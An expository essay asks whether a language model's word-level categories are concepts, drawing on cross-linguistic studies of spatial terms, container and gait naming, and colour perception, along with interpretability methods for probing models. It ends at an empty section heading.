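# Are a language model's word categories its concepts? Lexical tests and what they can show

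## Words, categories and concepts, in people and in language models

Languages group things and events under words in different ways. The Korean verb *kkita*, for example, means roughly to fit one thing tightly into or onto another. Korean speakers use it for putting a cassette in its case, joining two Lego pieces, putting a ring on a finger and putting the top on a pen. English uses *in* for the cassette and *on* for the ring and the pen top. Psychologists and linguists have long asked whether people who speak different languages also think with different categories. Researchers now ask much the same about language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn mostly from written text.

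English *in* has no exact match in Korean either. It covers the cassette in its case and just as easily an apple in a bowl, for which Korean speakers use another verb. Choi, McDonough and colleagues (1999), in *Early Sensitivity to Language-Specific Spatial Categories in English and Korean*, describe the two systems as cross-cutting, which is a stronger claim than saying that one language has the finer vocabulary:

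| Action | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| cassette into its case | *in* | *kkita* |
| apple into a bowl | *in* | *nehta* (put loosely in or around) |
| ring onto a finger | *on* | *kkita* |
| cup onto a table | *on* | *nohta* (put down on a surface) |

A word-level category is the set of things or situations that one word covers. "Category" here does not mean part of speech. *Kkita* is a verb and *in* is a particle, but Choi and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because Korean verbs express spatial relations that English expresses with particles and prepositions. Children learn these categories early. The same researchers showed pairs of scenes to toddlers aged 18 to 23 months, 20 learning English and 10 learning Korean. The word *in* or *kkita* drew the toddlers' gaze to the aspect of the scene that matters in their own language.

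The boundaries of *kkita* are less clear-cut than in the table. Chang, Choi and Ko asked Korean-speaking adults and children aged three to six to describe spatial scenes. Both groups chose tight-fit terms based partly on how the two objects normally fit together (rings tend to fit tightly on fingers), and the adults and older children did so more than the younger children. So knowing how to use *kkita* partly involves knowing about objects such as rings and fingers, and text could plausibly supply much of that knowledge.

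*How thought is mapped into words* (Malt and Majid, 2013) reviews how languages differ in their words for colours, body parts, kin, containers and actions. Where English speakers use *on*, Dutch speakers use *op* for a plate resting on a table and *aan* for clothes on a washing line. English speakers distinguish *holding* from *carrying* by whether the person is moving. Navajo speakers ignore that difference and choose a verb by the nature of the object and how the person supports it. Some variation is inevitable, since people can perceive far more distinctions than any vocabulary could label. But Malt and Majid also find patterns that recur across languages, which point to shared perception, shared needs and real breaks in the structure of the world.

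### Three things called a concept

Whether a word-level category is also a concept depends on what "concept" means, and people who write about language models use the term in at least three ways.

In one sense, a concept is the knowledge tied to a particular word of a particular language, called a lexicalized concept. Malt, Gennari and colleagues, in *Where are the Concepts?*, give the example of English *bottle* and Spanish *botella*. Speakers apply the two words to somewhat different objects and draw somewhat different implications from them, so the lexicalized concepts also differ somewhat. Words reveal concepts in this sense by definition. Rodd (2026), in *Word Meaning*, defines a word's meaning similarly, as the knowledge associated with a word form that captures what it refers to and how people use and understand it.

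Psychologists are usually interested in general-purpose concepts. Malt and colleagues draw on several definitions to describe such a concept as a stable unit of knowledge in long-term memory that represents a meaningful set of things in the world and serves as an element of more complex thoughts. People use these concepts to sort things, remember them and draw inferences about them, whether or not they have words for the concepts. Not all psychologists accept this definition, and some doubt that concepts are stable units at all, but most of the debate about language and thought assumes something like it.

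Malt and colleagues object that studying only lexicalized concepts would assume an answer to the main question. If the knowledge attached to words were the whole stock of concepts, then language would have created that stock, and research on the concepts of animals or of infants without language would have no subject. Yet McDonough, Choi and Mandler (2003), in *Understanding spatial relations*, found that infants of 9 to 14 months already distinguish tight containment from loose containment. Korean speakers use *kkita* for the first and *nehta* for the second, while English speakers use *in* for both. The study measured where the infants looked, which is decent evidence that they group the scenes but much weaker evidence that they can reason with the grouping. Among adults, too, naming and judgments of similarity can diverge.

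A language may also have no single word for a category that its speakers understand well. This is called a lexical gap. In *Cognitive Linguistics*, Croft and Cruse repeat an example from the linguist Charles Fillmore. German has the word *Kathete* for either of the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, but most English speakers know no such word. They still understand *hypotenuse* just as well, as long as they know what a right-angled triangle is.

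The remaining use of "concept" comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a model do. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a concept as a description, in terms people can understand, of a regularity the model learned in training. Its examples include words that start with "anti-", direct objects, names of capital cities and legal terminology. The definition is broad enough to include a spelling pattern, and it doesn't require the model to use the pattern to sort or infer anything, so "nameable pattern" would be a more modest term.

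To name what a unit of a model responds to, researchers usually collect the stretches of text that activate it most strongly and have another language model write a phrase for what they share, such as "references to the 1980s". To check the phrase, they can have a model use it to predict when the unit will respond. Feldhus and Kopf report that when this method was applied early on to the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or better, where 1 is perfect agreement between predicted and actual responses. One reason is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Many researchers have therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, hoping to find features that each have one meaning. These auxiliary networks re-describe a model's internal activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

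Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, argues that even these features fall far short of human concepts, which people combine freely and which remain stable across encounters and individuals. She points to comparisons in which only a fraction of the features reappeared after retraining with a different random starting point. This is a serious problem, but researchers retrain the autoencoder in such comparisons, so the instability may come more from the autoencoder than from the language model. She also asks for criteria that would separate a concept that a model really encodes from a feature that merely correlates with the tool used to find it, and this demand is harder to set aside.

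If researchers recognise a pattern only when someone can describe it in a short phrase, their method is poorly suited to finding categories that no word or phrase expresses.

### What a word brings with it

The discussion so far has treated a word as a label for a set of cases with a boundary. Cognitive linguistics, an approach to language that began to emerge in the 1970s, gives reasons to think that this leaves too much out. According to Croft and Cruse, cognitive linguists hold that knowledge of language is fundamentally the same kind of thing as other conceptual knowledge, and that people use it with the same mental abilities. This view is compatible with the gap between words and general-purpose concepts, because word meanings can consist of conceptual material without each word corresponding to exactly one concept.

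The psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that membership in a category comes in degrees, known as typicality. A robin is a better example of a bird than an ostrich is, and people identify a carrot as a vegetable more readily than they do a pumpkin. The best examples of a category are its prototype. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* cautions that Rosch's results show only that a theory of concepts has to accommodate such effects, not that concepts *are* prototypes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection to equating the two is still hard to answer. A goldfish is a typical pet fish but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, so the prototype of "pet fish" does not follow from the prototypes of "pet" and "fish".

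Fillmore added frames, the schematic situations against which people understand a word. People need to know about sellers, goods and money to understand *buy*, and about marriage and death to understand *widow*. *Vegetarian* makes sense only where eating meat is common. On this view, knowing a word can't be cleanly separated from knowing how the world works.

Words also differ in how they present a situation, which linguists call construal. Verhagen (2007), in *Construal and perspectivisation*, takes an example from the linguist Ronald Langacker in which the same stars can be called a constellation, a cluster of stars or specks of light in the sky. *Constellation* calls on a cultural tradition about the sky, while *specks* draws attention to the many separate points. "X is above Y" and "Y is below X" are true of the same arrangements but use different objects as the reference point. Verhagen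 also notes that a language may lack some of the options that another provides, which limits a speaker's choice of construal.

Two words can apply to the same situations and still differ in meaning. So a test that checks only which cases a language model applies a word to measures the word-level category, and may miss much of the lexicalized concept.

### How a language model handles a word

A language model's software first cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each a whole word or a piece of one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how the transformer, the dominant design, processes these tokens. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token embedding, which is the same wherever that token occurs. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's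 list with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens (in models that generate text, normally only the ones before it). In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information about *class* to the list for *it*.

A token's contextual state is the list of numbers it has acquired at a given layer. Ambiguous words show most clearly why it matters to distinguish this state from the token's embedding, and Rodd observes that nearly all common words are ambiguous. If *bark* is a single token, it has the same embedding whether it refers to a tree or a dog. Its contextual states after "the oak's" and after "the dog's" can differ, and they generally have to differ for the model to predict what comes next.

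From the final state at the end of the text so far, the model computes a score $z_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{next token} = k \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A well-trained model assigns a high probability to "be" as the next token after "To be or not to". In the first stage of training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. To generate text, software chooses a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

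To find out whether such a model has the category of *kkita*, a researcher could look in three places, some more informative than others.

The names a language model produces are the easiest evidence to get about its categories. A researcher can describe an event in Korean, leave out the verb, and check whether the model gives *kkita* (roughly, "fit tightly") a high probability for a ring pushed onto a finger and a low one for an apple dropped in a bowl. This is a lexical test, one that uses words to find out what concepts a subject has. Success shows that the model has command of the word's category, but not whether it uses that grouping when no name is required.

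Researchers can also look for categories in the neighbourhoods of the token embeddings. They treat each embedding as a point in a space with many dimensions and measure how close two of them, $u$ and $v$, lie, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$. Closeness of this kind reflects how words occur together, which doesn't always match how they are categorised. Rodd gives the example of *tea*, whose meaning a model derives from phrases such as *a cup of tea*, *tea and coffee* and *tea leaves*. These phrases link tea to cups as well as to coffee, though only coffee belongs in a category with tea. A worse limitation here is that the embedding table has entries only for tokens. A category without a word has no point of its own there, so nobody could discover it by listing a token's neighbours.

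The first layers stay close to the tokens themselves and the last ones prepare the scores for the next token, so a common rule of thumb is that the middle layers are the most likely to hold something more abstract. A researcher can give the model descriptions of tight and loose fits that never use *kkita*, and train a probe, a small classifier, to distinguish the two using only the contextual states from these layers. A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as Millière and Buckner stress, not that the model relies on it. Testing that requires an intervention, in which researchers change the internal state and check the effect on the model's behaviour. When one group erased information about grammatical number from a model's states, the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is good evidence that it had been using that information.

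### What "trained only on text" means

Much of the interest in language models comes from the idea that they learn from words alone. A child learning *kkita* handles rings and pen tops, whereas a model trained only on text has just the sentences that mention them. If the model still sorts events as Korean speakers do, the patterns in the text must have been enough for it to learn to do so.

Many of today's leading models are now trained on images as well as text, and some on audio too, so a model may have processed thousands of captioned photographs of rings on fingers. If such a model groups drinking vessels sensibly, it may have learned the grouping from pictures, so the result is weak evidence of what a model can learn from words alone.

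Next-token prediction is only the first stage of training, even for models trained without images. Millière and Buckner explain that developers start with text and code, often trillions of words, and then train the model further on example conversations and on responses that people have ranked. Some developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results such as a correct answer. All of this training can use only text, so the model can still be strictly text-only, but its answers now also reflect which answers people preferred. A finished chatbot and a model trained only on next-token prediction can therefore give different results in an experiment for reasons unrelated to concepts.

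The first question about any of these models is whether it has categories that it uses for more than producing and interpreting words. If it does, it would treat tight-fitting events alike, or draw the same inferences from them, even when no name for them appears and none is asked for. The second question is whether those categories follow the words the model learned, so that a model trained on Korean would group the ring with the cassette where a model trained on English would not.

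## Where people's words and concepts come apart

Psychologists can study both of these questions in people by comparing two tasks. Some people name a set of things, and others sort the same things by how alike they seem. If speakers of two languages name the things differently but sort them in similar ways, their words are a poor guide to how they group things.

### Three ways words could relate to concepts

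Malt and colleagues distinguish three possible relations between words and general-purpose concepts.

The simplest view is that words reveal concepts directly, so anyone who knows the word *jar* has a concept that covers exactly the things called jars. Much research on concepts assumes this, usually with English nouns. But since languages divide the world differently, this view implies that English and Spanish speakers have substantially different concepts, and that learning words creates many of the concepts each group has. This is a strong form of linguistic relativity, and many psychologists who identify concepts by English words have never set out to defend it.

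Alternatively, people's concepts may not match their words. People learn a great deal by handling things, and limits on memory and attention apply whatever language they speak. Someone whose language has one word for bottles and jars will still notice which pours well. On this view, language could influence concepts somewhat, but a researcher couldn't identify the concepts from a list of words.

It is also possible that words reveal something about concepts only when researchers pool naming data from many people, ideally speakers of several languages, and analyse the pattern. The quirks of each language might then partly cancel out, leaving some evidence of what the speakers share. This is consistent with the dissociation view that single words mislead, but naming data would still be useful.

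Malt and colleagues argue that psychologists can use English words as shorthand for concepts only if the two match, which is the point in dispute. How well they match probably depends on the domain. Malt and Majid describe the anthropologist Brent Berlin's research on plant names among the Tzeltal Maya of Mexico and the Aguaruna of Peru, in which about 60% of the named groupings closely matched botanists' species. But English also has *weed* and *vegetable*, which group plants by their role in human life.

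### Comparing names with similarity, step by step

In an invented example of the comparison, speakers of two languages, Northern and Southern, name five containers: a wine bottle, an oil bottle, a wide-necked milk bottle, a jam jar and a honey jar. Northern speakers call the wine and oil bottles *pelu* and the other three containers *mota*. Southern speakers call all three bottles *dak* and the two jars *fim*. The languages therefore differ only in how they group the milk bottle.

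The researcher first builds a table, or matrix, of shared names. For each speaker and each pair of objects (five objects make ten pairs), she writes 1 if the speaker gave both objects the same name and 0 if not. She then adds up the results for each language.

To build the matrix of judged similarity, the researcher asks ten other speakers of each language to sort the containers into piles, then counts how many people put each pair in the same pile. Suppose everyone puts the wine and oil bottles in one pile and the two jars in another, and four people in each group leave the milk bottle on its own. Of the other six Northern speakers, four put the milk bottle with the jars and two put it with the bottles. Among the other six Southern speakers, these numbers are reversed.

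| Pair | Same name, Northern | Same name, Southern | Sorted together, Northern | Sorted together, Southern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wine bottle and oil bottle | yes | yes | 10 | 10 |
| jam jar and honey jar | yes | yes | 10 | 10 |
| milk bottle and either other bottle (2 pairs) | no | yes | 2 | 4 |
| milk bottle and either jar (2 pairs) | yes | no | 4 | 2 |
| wine or oil bottle and either jar (4 pairs) | no | no | 0 | 0 |

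She then correlates the matrices. If $A_{ij}$ is the value for objects $i$ and $j$ in one matrix, $B_{ij}$ the value in the other, and $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$ are the averages over all pairs, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(A_{ij}-\bar{A})(B_{ij}-\bar{B})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(A_{ij}-\bar{A})^2\,\sum_{i<j}(B_{ij}-\bar{B})^2}}$$

A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The naming matrices correlate at only 0.17 and the sorting matrices at 0.94, so speakers name the containers very differently but sort them almost identically.

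The groups do differ slightly on the milk bottle, which each group tends to sort with objects that share its name in that group's language. A high correlation over all the pairs shows that names don't determine how people sort, but it can easily hide a small effect of language on borderline objects.

The last step is multidimensional scaling, in which a program turns a matrix into a map. The more often people sorted or named two objects alike, the closer together the program places them. Stress measures how badly the map's distances fit the data, with 0 for a perfect fit. On both groups' sorting maps, the milk bottle lies between the bottles and the jars. It lies with the jars on a map of Northern names and with the bottles on a map of Southern names.

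If the researcher adds the two naming matrices together, the milk bottle moves to the middle. The pooled names correlate at 0.97 with the pooled sorting, compared with 0.74 for either language's names alone. Pooling works this well because the errors in the two languages' names go in opposite directions. If both languages had grouped the milk bottle with the jars, pooling would have kept the error.

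### Bottles, jars and other containers

Studies of real containers have produced results similar to those with invented ones. In 1999 Malt, Steven Sloman and others compared how speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese name common household containers with how similar they judge them to be. They found that the three groups' similarity judgments corresponded strongly, although their naming patterns were distinctly different. Eef Ameel and others found much the same in 2005 with Belgian speakers of French and Dutch. Belgians presumably have similar things in their kitchens whichever language they speak, so unfamiliar objects are unlikely to explain the differences in naming.

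In the 1999 study, containers that formed a tight cluster in the similarity judgments still tended to share a name within each language. The languages differed more in how they named containers outside any cluster.

### Walking, hopping and marching in four languages

Containers differ from place to place, but people everywhere move their legs in much the same ways. Malt, Ameel and colleagues (2013) therefore studied words for human gaits in English, Dutch, Spanish and Japanese in *Human locomotion in languages*. They started with more than 250 English verbs for manners of movement and kept those for upright gaits. They then added a few phrases, such as *running in place*, and gaits that Japanese and Argentinean informants thought the English terms missed. An American student trained in dance acted them out on an outdoor walkway. This produced 57 videos, and the researchers kept the 36 that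 contrasted most clearly, each about three or four seconds long.

For the naming task, 30 English, 26 Dutch, 22 Spanish and 25 Japanese speakers completed the sentence "She is…" for every clip, in their own language. The researchers ignored ad hoc modifiers, so "walking fast" counted as *walk*. A separate group of 20 English, 20 Dutch, 15 Spanish and 24 Japanese speakers sorted the clips. Each person saw all 36 clips playing in a loop on one screen and dragged them into as many boxes as they liked, according to how the body and limbs moved. In a second sort, anyone who had made five boxes or fewer had to divide them further, and everyone else had to combine some. A pair of clips scored 2 if a person put both clips in the same box both times, 1 if only once, and 0 if never.

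The vocabularies differed in size. The researchers counted a name if it was the most common answer for at least one clip and at least 30% of speakers agreed on it. English had 14 such names, Dutch 11, Japanese 7 and Spanish 5. Spanish speakers used *saltar* for clips that English speakers divided among *hop*, *jump* and *leap*.

With 36 clips there are 630 pairs, and each matrix holds one number for each pair. These are the correlations between languages:

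| Languages | Sorting | Naming |
|---|---|---|
| English and Dutch | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| English and Spanish | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| English and Japanese | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Dutch and Spanish | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Dutch and Japanese | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Spanish and Japanese | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The 630 values are not independent, because every clip belongs to 35 pairs. The researchers therefore used a Mantel test, which shuffles the clips' labels many times to see how high a correlation chance alone would produce. All twelve correlations were far above chance.

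On average, speakers of different languages agree more in sorting than in naming, but the correlations differ by only about 0.1, and for Dutch and Japanese they don't differ. The correlations alone are fairly modest evidence that sorting and naming dissociate. The evidence is stronger when they are compared with the agreement within each language. The researchers measured this by splitting each language group in half and comparing the halves, with a correction for the smaller groups. For sorting, the halves agreed at 0.90 to 0.92, so people agreed with speakers of another language nearly as well as with speakers of their own, except between Dutch and Japanese. For naming, the halves agreed at 0.86 to 0.96, which leaves a wider gap between agreement within a language and agreement across languages.

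Names follow physical likeness to some extent. Each language's naming matrix had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.64 with the combined sorting data from all four groups, which accounts for 31 to 41% of the variation in naming.

The maps show what the groups have in common. On the map of the combined sorting data, the main division is between gaits in which the legs swing like pendulums, as in walking, and gaits in which the body bounces, as in running and hopping. Speed and forcefulness also matter. The map of the combined names has the same main division, except that one clip of trotting falls on the wrong side. When Malt and colleagues mapped each language's names separately, the results were much less orderly. In English, running was grouped with the walking gaits, and in Spanish, walking backwards and several kinds of marching were grouped with the bouncing ones.

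These results count heavily against inferring concepts directly from words, because the four vocabularies would give four different answers. *Do words reveal concepts?* concludes that pooled naming and similarity data from these four languages converge on an organisation that no single language would have suggested. Malt and colleagues add that scaling can discover common patterns but cannot invent them. That claim is a little too strong, since scaling produces a map from almost any data. The combined maps had stress values of 0.22 for sorting and 0.25 for naming. Random data would very probably have fitted worse, but two dimensions still leave out much of the detail.

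Pooling the four languages' names also missed a group that people made in the sorting task. They separated running, hopping and jumping in place from the same movements going forward, and grouped them with walking and marching in place. None of the four languages has a single name for all these gaits in place, and the group does not appear on the map of combined names. Japanese comes closest, with *ashibumi-suru* for walking and marching in place, but its speakers didn't use that name for running, hopping or jumping in place. A larger sample of languages might include one that names the whole group.

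People understand gaits similarly, but their languages name them differently, partly because of grammar. English and Dutch usually express the manner of a movement in the main verb. Spanish and Japanese more often use the main verb for the path, as in Spanish *subir*, "go up", and have fewer verbs for gaits. History also matters, because speakers inherit words that earlier speakers chose for their own reasons. For example, Japanese speakers called two of the clips *sukippu-suru* and *janpu-suru*, which come from English *skip* and *jump*.

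### Could people be sorting by name?

Perhaps people silently named the clips and then sorted the names. If so, the similarity task would be a second naming task, and we could learn nothing from it about concepts apart from words.

The design makes it less likely that people sorted the clips by name. The sorting instructions never mentioned names, and nobody took part in both tasks, so no one had just named the clips before sorting them. The results are stronger evidence. If people had sorted by the usual verbs, Spanish speakers would have put hopping and jumping together as *saltar*, English speakers would have separated them, and the sorting would have differed between languages about as much as the naming did. Sorting by the usual verbs also could not have produced the whole group of in-place movements in any of the four languages.

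Phrases could have guided the sorting, however. Speakers of all four languages added words for location when they named those clips, and Spanish speakers often said whether a *saltar* was on one foot or two. So people may still have used inner speech to sort the clips, as long as they used phrases and not just single words. Psychologists test for this more directly with verbal interference, in which people repeat words or numbers during the task so that they can't easily use inner speech to do it.

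The instructions raise a separate problem, because they told people to attend to how the body moved. That may have produced more agreement than a freer task would have. Language does sometimes show up in such judgments. Henrik Saalbach and Mutsumi Imai studied Mandarin classifiers, words that accompany nouns in expressions of quantity and sort them into groups. As Malt and colleagues report, the classifiers had no effect on speakers' judgments of objects in several tasks but a small effect in two others. The dissociation view allows for such effects. (For a text-only model, the counterpart of a similarity task has to present its items in words, so covert naming is harder still to rule out.)

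### What if concepts are just word knowledge?

Another objection is that the investigation depends on the definition of "concept". If people have only the concepts they have words for, then speakers whose words divide gaits differently have different concepts of gaits, regardless of how they sort the clips.

Malt and colleagues see nothing wrong with studying lexicalized concepts, those that have words, but they give two objections to treating these as people's main stock of concepts. Doing so would prejudge whether the language people speak shapes how they think. It would also imply that people think mainly in word meanings, whereas cognitive scientists generally accept that people think in something other than the language they speak.

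Malt and colleagues also point out that researchers who rely on words have usually wanted to study something other than words. Eleanor Rosch, for example, wanted to show that the world has a structure of its own, which people recognise. A study that uses only English words can't test that, because it can't separate the structure of the world from the conventions of English. Malt and colleagues therefore suggest that much of the existing research on concepts is sound but mislabelled, and that it is about what people know about words.

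The psychologist Gregory Murphy takes a position in between. He uses English words to identify concepts in most of *The Big Book of Concepts*, but in his chapter on word meaning he allows that a word may express only part of a concept, or several concepts together. Malt and colleagues reply that he then needs another way to identify the underlying concepts. This is a fair demand, but they also need such a method.

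### Are there discrete concepts at all?

Malt and colleagues come to doubt that their data contain concepts in the usual sense. Gaits cluster into two groups at the highest level, pendulum-like and bouncing, and into more groups at each level below. The data don't show which level contains *the* concepts. The researchers also note that the standard definitions of a concept are vague, and that some widely used cognitive psychology textbooks have dropped their chapters on concepts.

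They suggest describing what people know about a domain by the dimensions along which they compare things, such as speed or bounciness for gaits. Which dimensions matter would depend on the task. This fits how people draw inferences, since named categories are often a poor basis for them. Beach chairs are light and armchairs are heavy, so people can't infer much about whether they can carry something from the fact that it is called a *chair*. A husky is domesticated like a chihuahua, but it may be more like a wolf in size and tolerance of cold. People who infer such properties correctly may be relying on resemblance to things they know rather than on category membership.

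Most theorists of concepts disagree. Susan Carey holds that concepts are the units that make up beliefs and theories, and Jerry Fodor called a theory of concepts the heart of a cognitive science. Their view has an advantage in explaining how thoughts fit together. Someone who believes that joggers get thirsty and that Ann is a jogger can conclude that Ann gets thirsty. This inference seems to require that "jogger" contribute the same thing to both beliefs, and it isn't obvious how a position on a map of speed and bounciness could do that. Douglas Medin and Lance Rips concede that concepts are hard to define, but write that "no one doubts" they are fundamental to mental life.

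The locomotion data can't settle this dispute, because they are combined across people. In the invented example, every speaker gave the milk bottle a definite place, alone or in a pile with other containers. Its position looked like a matter of degree only in the totals, where two people grouped it one way and four the other. Real people's concepts of gaits could likewise have sharp boundaries that differ a little from person to person, and the combined map would still look continuous. A better test would have the same people group the same clips on several occasions and for several purposes. It would be evidence for discrete concepts if each person's boundaries stayed in place, and for Malt's dimensions if they moved with the purpose.

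## Strong and weak linguistic relativity in human experiments

The studies of containers and gaits leave room for smaller effects of language on thought. Linguistic relativity, also called the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis after Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf, is the idea that the language people speak affects how they think. Kaplan (2016), in *My language limits my thoughts*, explains that both men argued for stronger and weaker versions of it at different times.

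### What each claim predicts

Strong relativity is the claim that the categories of a language fix or limit the concepts its speakers can have. As a general claim, it fails if people have even one concept that their language doesn't express. Kaplan gives everyday examples. English has no ordinary name for the second toe, but English speakers can tell it from the third. People also invent things before they name them, and a teacher can explain what a logarithm is to students who have never heard the word.

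A defender could reply that English can refer to the second toe as "the toe next to the big toe", and that the strong claim covers only what a language cannot express at all. But phrases can express most things, so cases where this version applies are hard to find. The best candidate is exact numbers in languages without words for them. Kaplan also reports an objection from John Lucy, who thinks linguists spend too much time refuting the strong version when most researchers study weaker ones.

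According to weak relativity, the categories of a language influence memory, attention or judgment but do not determine concepts. This view includes several claims, and a result that refutes one may not refute the others.

| Weak claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Names affect memory | People confuse two colours more often if their language gives both the same name | Speakers of languages with different boundaries confuse the same colours |
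| Names affect the speed of discrimination | People tell two colours apart faster if their language names them differently | Equally different colours take equally long, whatever their names |
| Language directs attention while people prepare to speak | People look early at what their next sentence will mention | Speakers of different languages look at the same things before they describe a scene |

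A study that finds no difference counts against a claim only if it was large enough to detect a small one.

The attention claim is the most modest, and the evidence for it is fairly good. In 2008 Anna Papafragou, Justin Hulbert and John Trueswell tracked the eyes of English and Greek speakers as they watched clips of people travelling. Greek verbs, like Spanish ones, often express the path of a movement rather than its manner. When people were preparing to describe a clip, each group looked early at the part of the scene that its verbs express. When they only had to remember the clip, the two groups at first looked at much the same things. *Entropy as a Lens*, a study of how architects look at scenes, describes a bolder "seeing-for-speaking" hypothesis that grammar shapes visual attention and, through it, perception.

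Kaplan points out that to support the other two claims, researchers must also show that language caused the difference between groups. For example, a society that never needs to count large quantities may lack both number words and practice with numbers. Perception could also influence vocabulary. In a BioEd Online report on Russian speakers and shades of blue, the vision scientist Angela Brown asked whether Russians have a word for light blue because they see it as distinct. She noted that strong sunlight can yellow the lens of the eye, which might explain why many tropical languages have one word for green and blue.

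### Colour names, memory and similarity

Most experiments on linguistic relativity use colour, because it varies continuously and researchers can measure how far apart two colours are without naming them.

In an early experiment in 1954, Roger Brown and Eric Lenneberg asked English speakers to name 24 colours and scored each colour for codability, roughly how quickly, briefly and consistently people named it. Other English speakers saw some of the colours, waited, and then tried to find them on a chart of 120. They tended to recognise the more codable colours better, especially when they had several to remember and a longer wait. But everyone in the study spoke English. A striking colour might also be easier both to name and to remember, without the name helping memory.

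Brent Berlin and Paul Kay made this alternative look more likely in 1969. They compared the basic colour terms of 20 languages and found that the terms centred on at most 11 categories, such as red, green and brown. Languages with few terms tended to have the same ones. All had terms for dark and light, and the next term was usually for red. Berlin and Kay interviewed mostly bilingual people living near San Francisco, a weak basis for claims about all languages, but later surveys have also found strong regularities in colour naming. Soon after Berlin and Kay's study, Eleanor Rosch, then publishing as Eleanor Heider, reported that the Dani of New Guinea, who have two basic colour terms, remembered the best examples of English colours better than other colours. This suggested that perception makes some colours memorable whatever people call them. Debi Roberson and others tried the same kind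 of test in 2000 with speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, and did not find that advantage, so failed replications have weakened the evidence both for and against linguistic relativity.

Kay himself later found an effect of language. In 1984 he and Willett Kempton tested speakers of English and of Tarahumara, a Mexican language with one word for both green and blue. Each person saw three coloured chips and picked the one most different from the other two. When the chips lay on both sides of the English boundary between green and blue, English speakers nearly always exaggerated the difference across it. Tarahumara speakers did so about half the time, the rate expected by chance.

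In a second experiment with English speakers, Kay and Kempton made the names useless by letting people see only two of the three chips at once. They pointed out that the middle chip was greener than one neighbour, then that it was bluer than the other. The middle chip now counted as both green and blue, so naming it no longer grouped it with either neighbour, and the exaggeration disappeared. The same people saw the same colours in both experiments, so a lasting change in how they perceived colour could hardly explain the first result.

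The psychologist Steven Pinker was unimpressed by such results. He argued that people who remember a colour as both an image and a word have two chances to get it right, and that people who must say which of three similar colours differs most may use the names because they have no other basis for choosing. To answer him, researchers needed a task that had a correct answer and required little memory.

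### The Russian blues

Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) designed such a task in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*. Russian has no single everyday word for blue, so speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. The researchers made 20 shades from light to dark blue and showed participants three squares at a time, one above two others. One of the lower squares matched the top square exactly, and participants pressed a key to show which. All three squares stayed in view until they answered.

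The researchers tested 26 Russian speakers and 24 English speakers in the Boston area and included 21 of each in their analysis. The wrong square was two steps from the right one in "near" trials and four steps away in "far" trials. At the end, each participant sorted the 20 shades into *goluboy* and *siniy*, or light blue and dark blue, so that the researchers could locate that person's boundary. The average boundary was almost the same in the two groups, at 8.7 and 8.6 on the 20-step scale. English speakers could therefore make the distinction too, and the experiment tested whether people use it when nobody asks them to.

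Participants did the task in three conditions. In one they did nothing else. In another they silently rehearsed an eight-digit number, and in the third they kept a pattern of black squares on a grid in mind. These were the average times for the near trials, in milliseconds:

| Second task | Russian speakers, across the boundary | Russian speakers, same side | English speakers, across the boundary | English speakers, same side |
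|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| grid pattern | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

Without a second task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the two colours had different Russian names. The grid-pattern task barely reduced this advantage, but the digit task removed it. English speakers showed no reliable advantage in any condition, and neither did Russian speakers in far trials.

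In the near trials without a second task, Russian speakers were faster across the boundary but less accurate, at 87% compared with 93% on the same side, so they may simply have answered more hastily. Winawer and colleagues ran two further analyses and concluded that haste could not explain their results. I think the grid condition supports that conclusion better than either analysis, because the speed advantage there was still about 109 milliseconds, while accuracy differed by only about two percentage points.

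*Language and Color Perception* describes a similar case in Korean, which has a colour boundary that English lacks. In experiments, only Korean speakers were better at telling colours apart across that boundary. The smallest difference that people could detect was the same in both groups, so Angela Brown's alternative explanation, that one group simply sees the distinction better, seems unlikely in this case.

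### Why rehearsing digits matters

Years of choosing between *goluboy* and *siniy* could affect colour discrimination in two ways. They might permanently make the visual system more sensitive to differences near the boundary. Or they might lead Russian speakers to silently activate the two words whenever they see the colours, which would give them an extra cue. Rehearsing digits for a minute or so couldn't reverse a permanent change in the visual system, but it could easily keep a person from using colour words. An effect that disappears during rehearsal and returns without it therefore probably depends on words used during the task.

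Any second task makes people slower and more distracted, so the grid condition is essential. Winawer and colleagues had checked beforehand that the two tasks were about equally hard, with people getting 95% of the grids and 96% of the numbers right. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* adds that a verbal interference effect doesn't imply that people use colour names as a deliberate strategy, because they may activate the names without meaning to. This possibility partly answers Pinker's objection.

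Results from verbal interference can be hard to interpret. In *Categorical Perception of Color in Tracking Depends on Language*, Sun, Gao and Zhang (2019) had people follow moving coloured objects and found that rehearsing colour words reduced the category effect, while rehearsing eight digits did not. They concluded that the effect comes from colour labels, which may remain available while people rehearse digits. But colour words could also interfere by bringing particular colours to mind. If researchers count interference from either digits or colour words as evidence for language, they need to say in advance which words should interfere with which task.

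### Left and right

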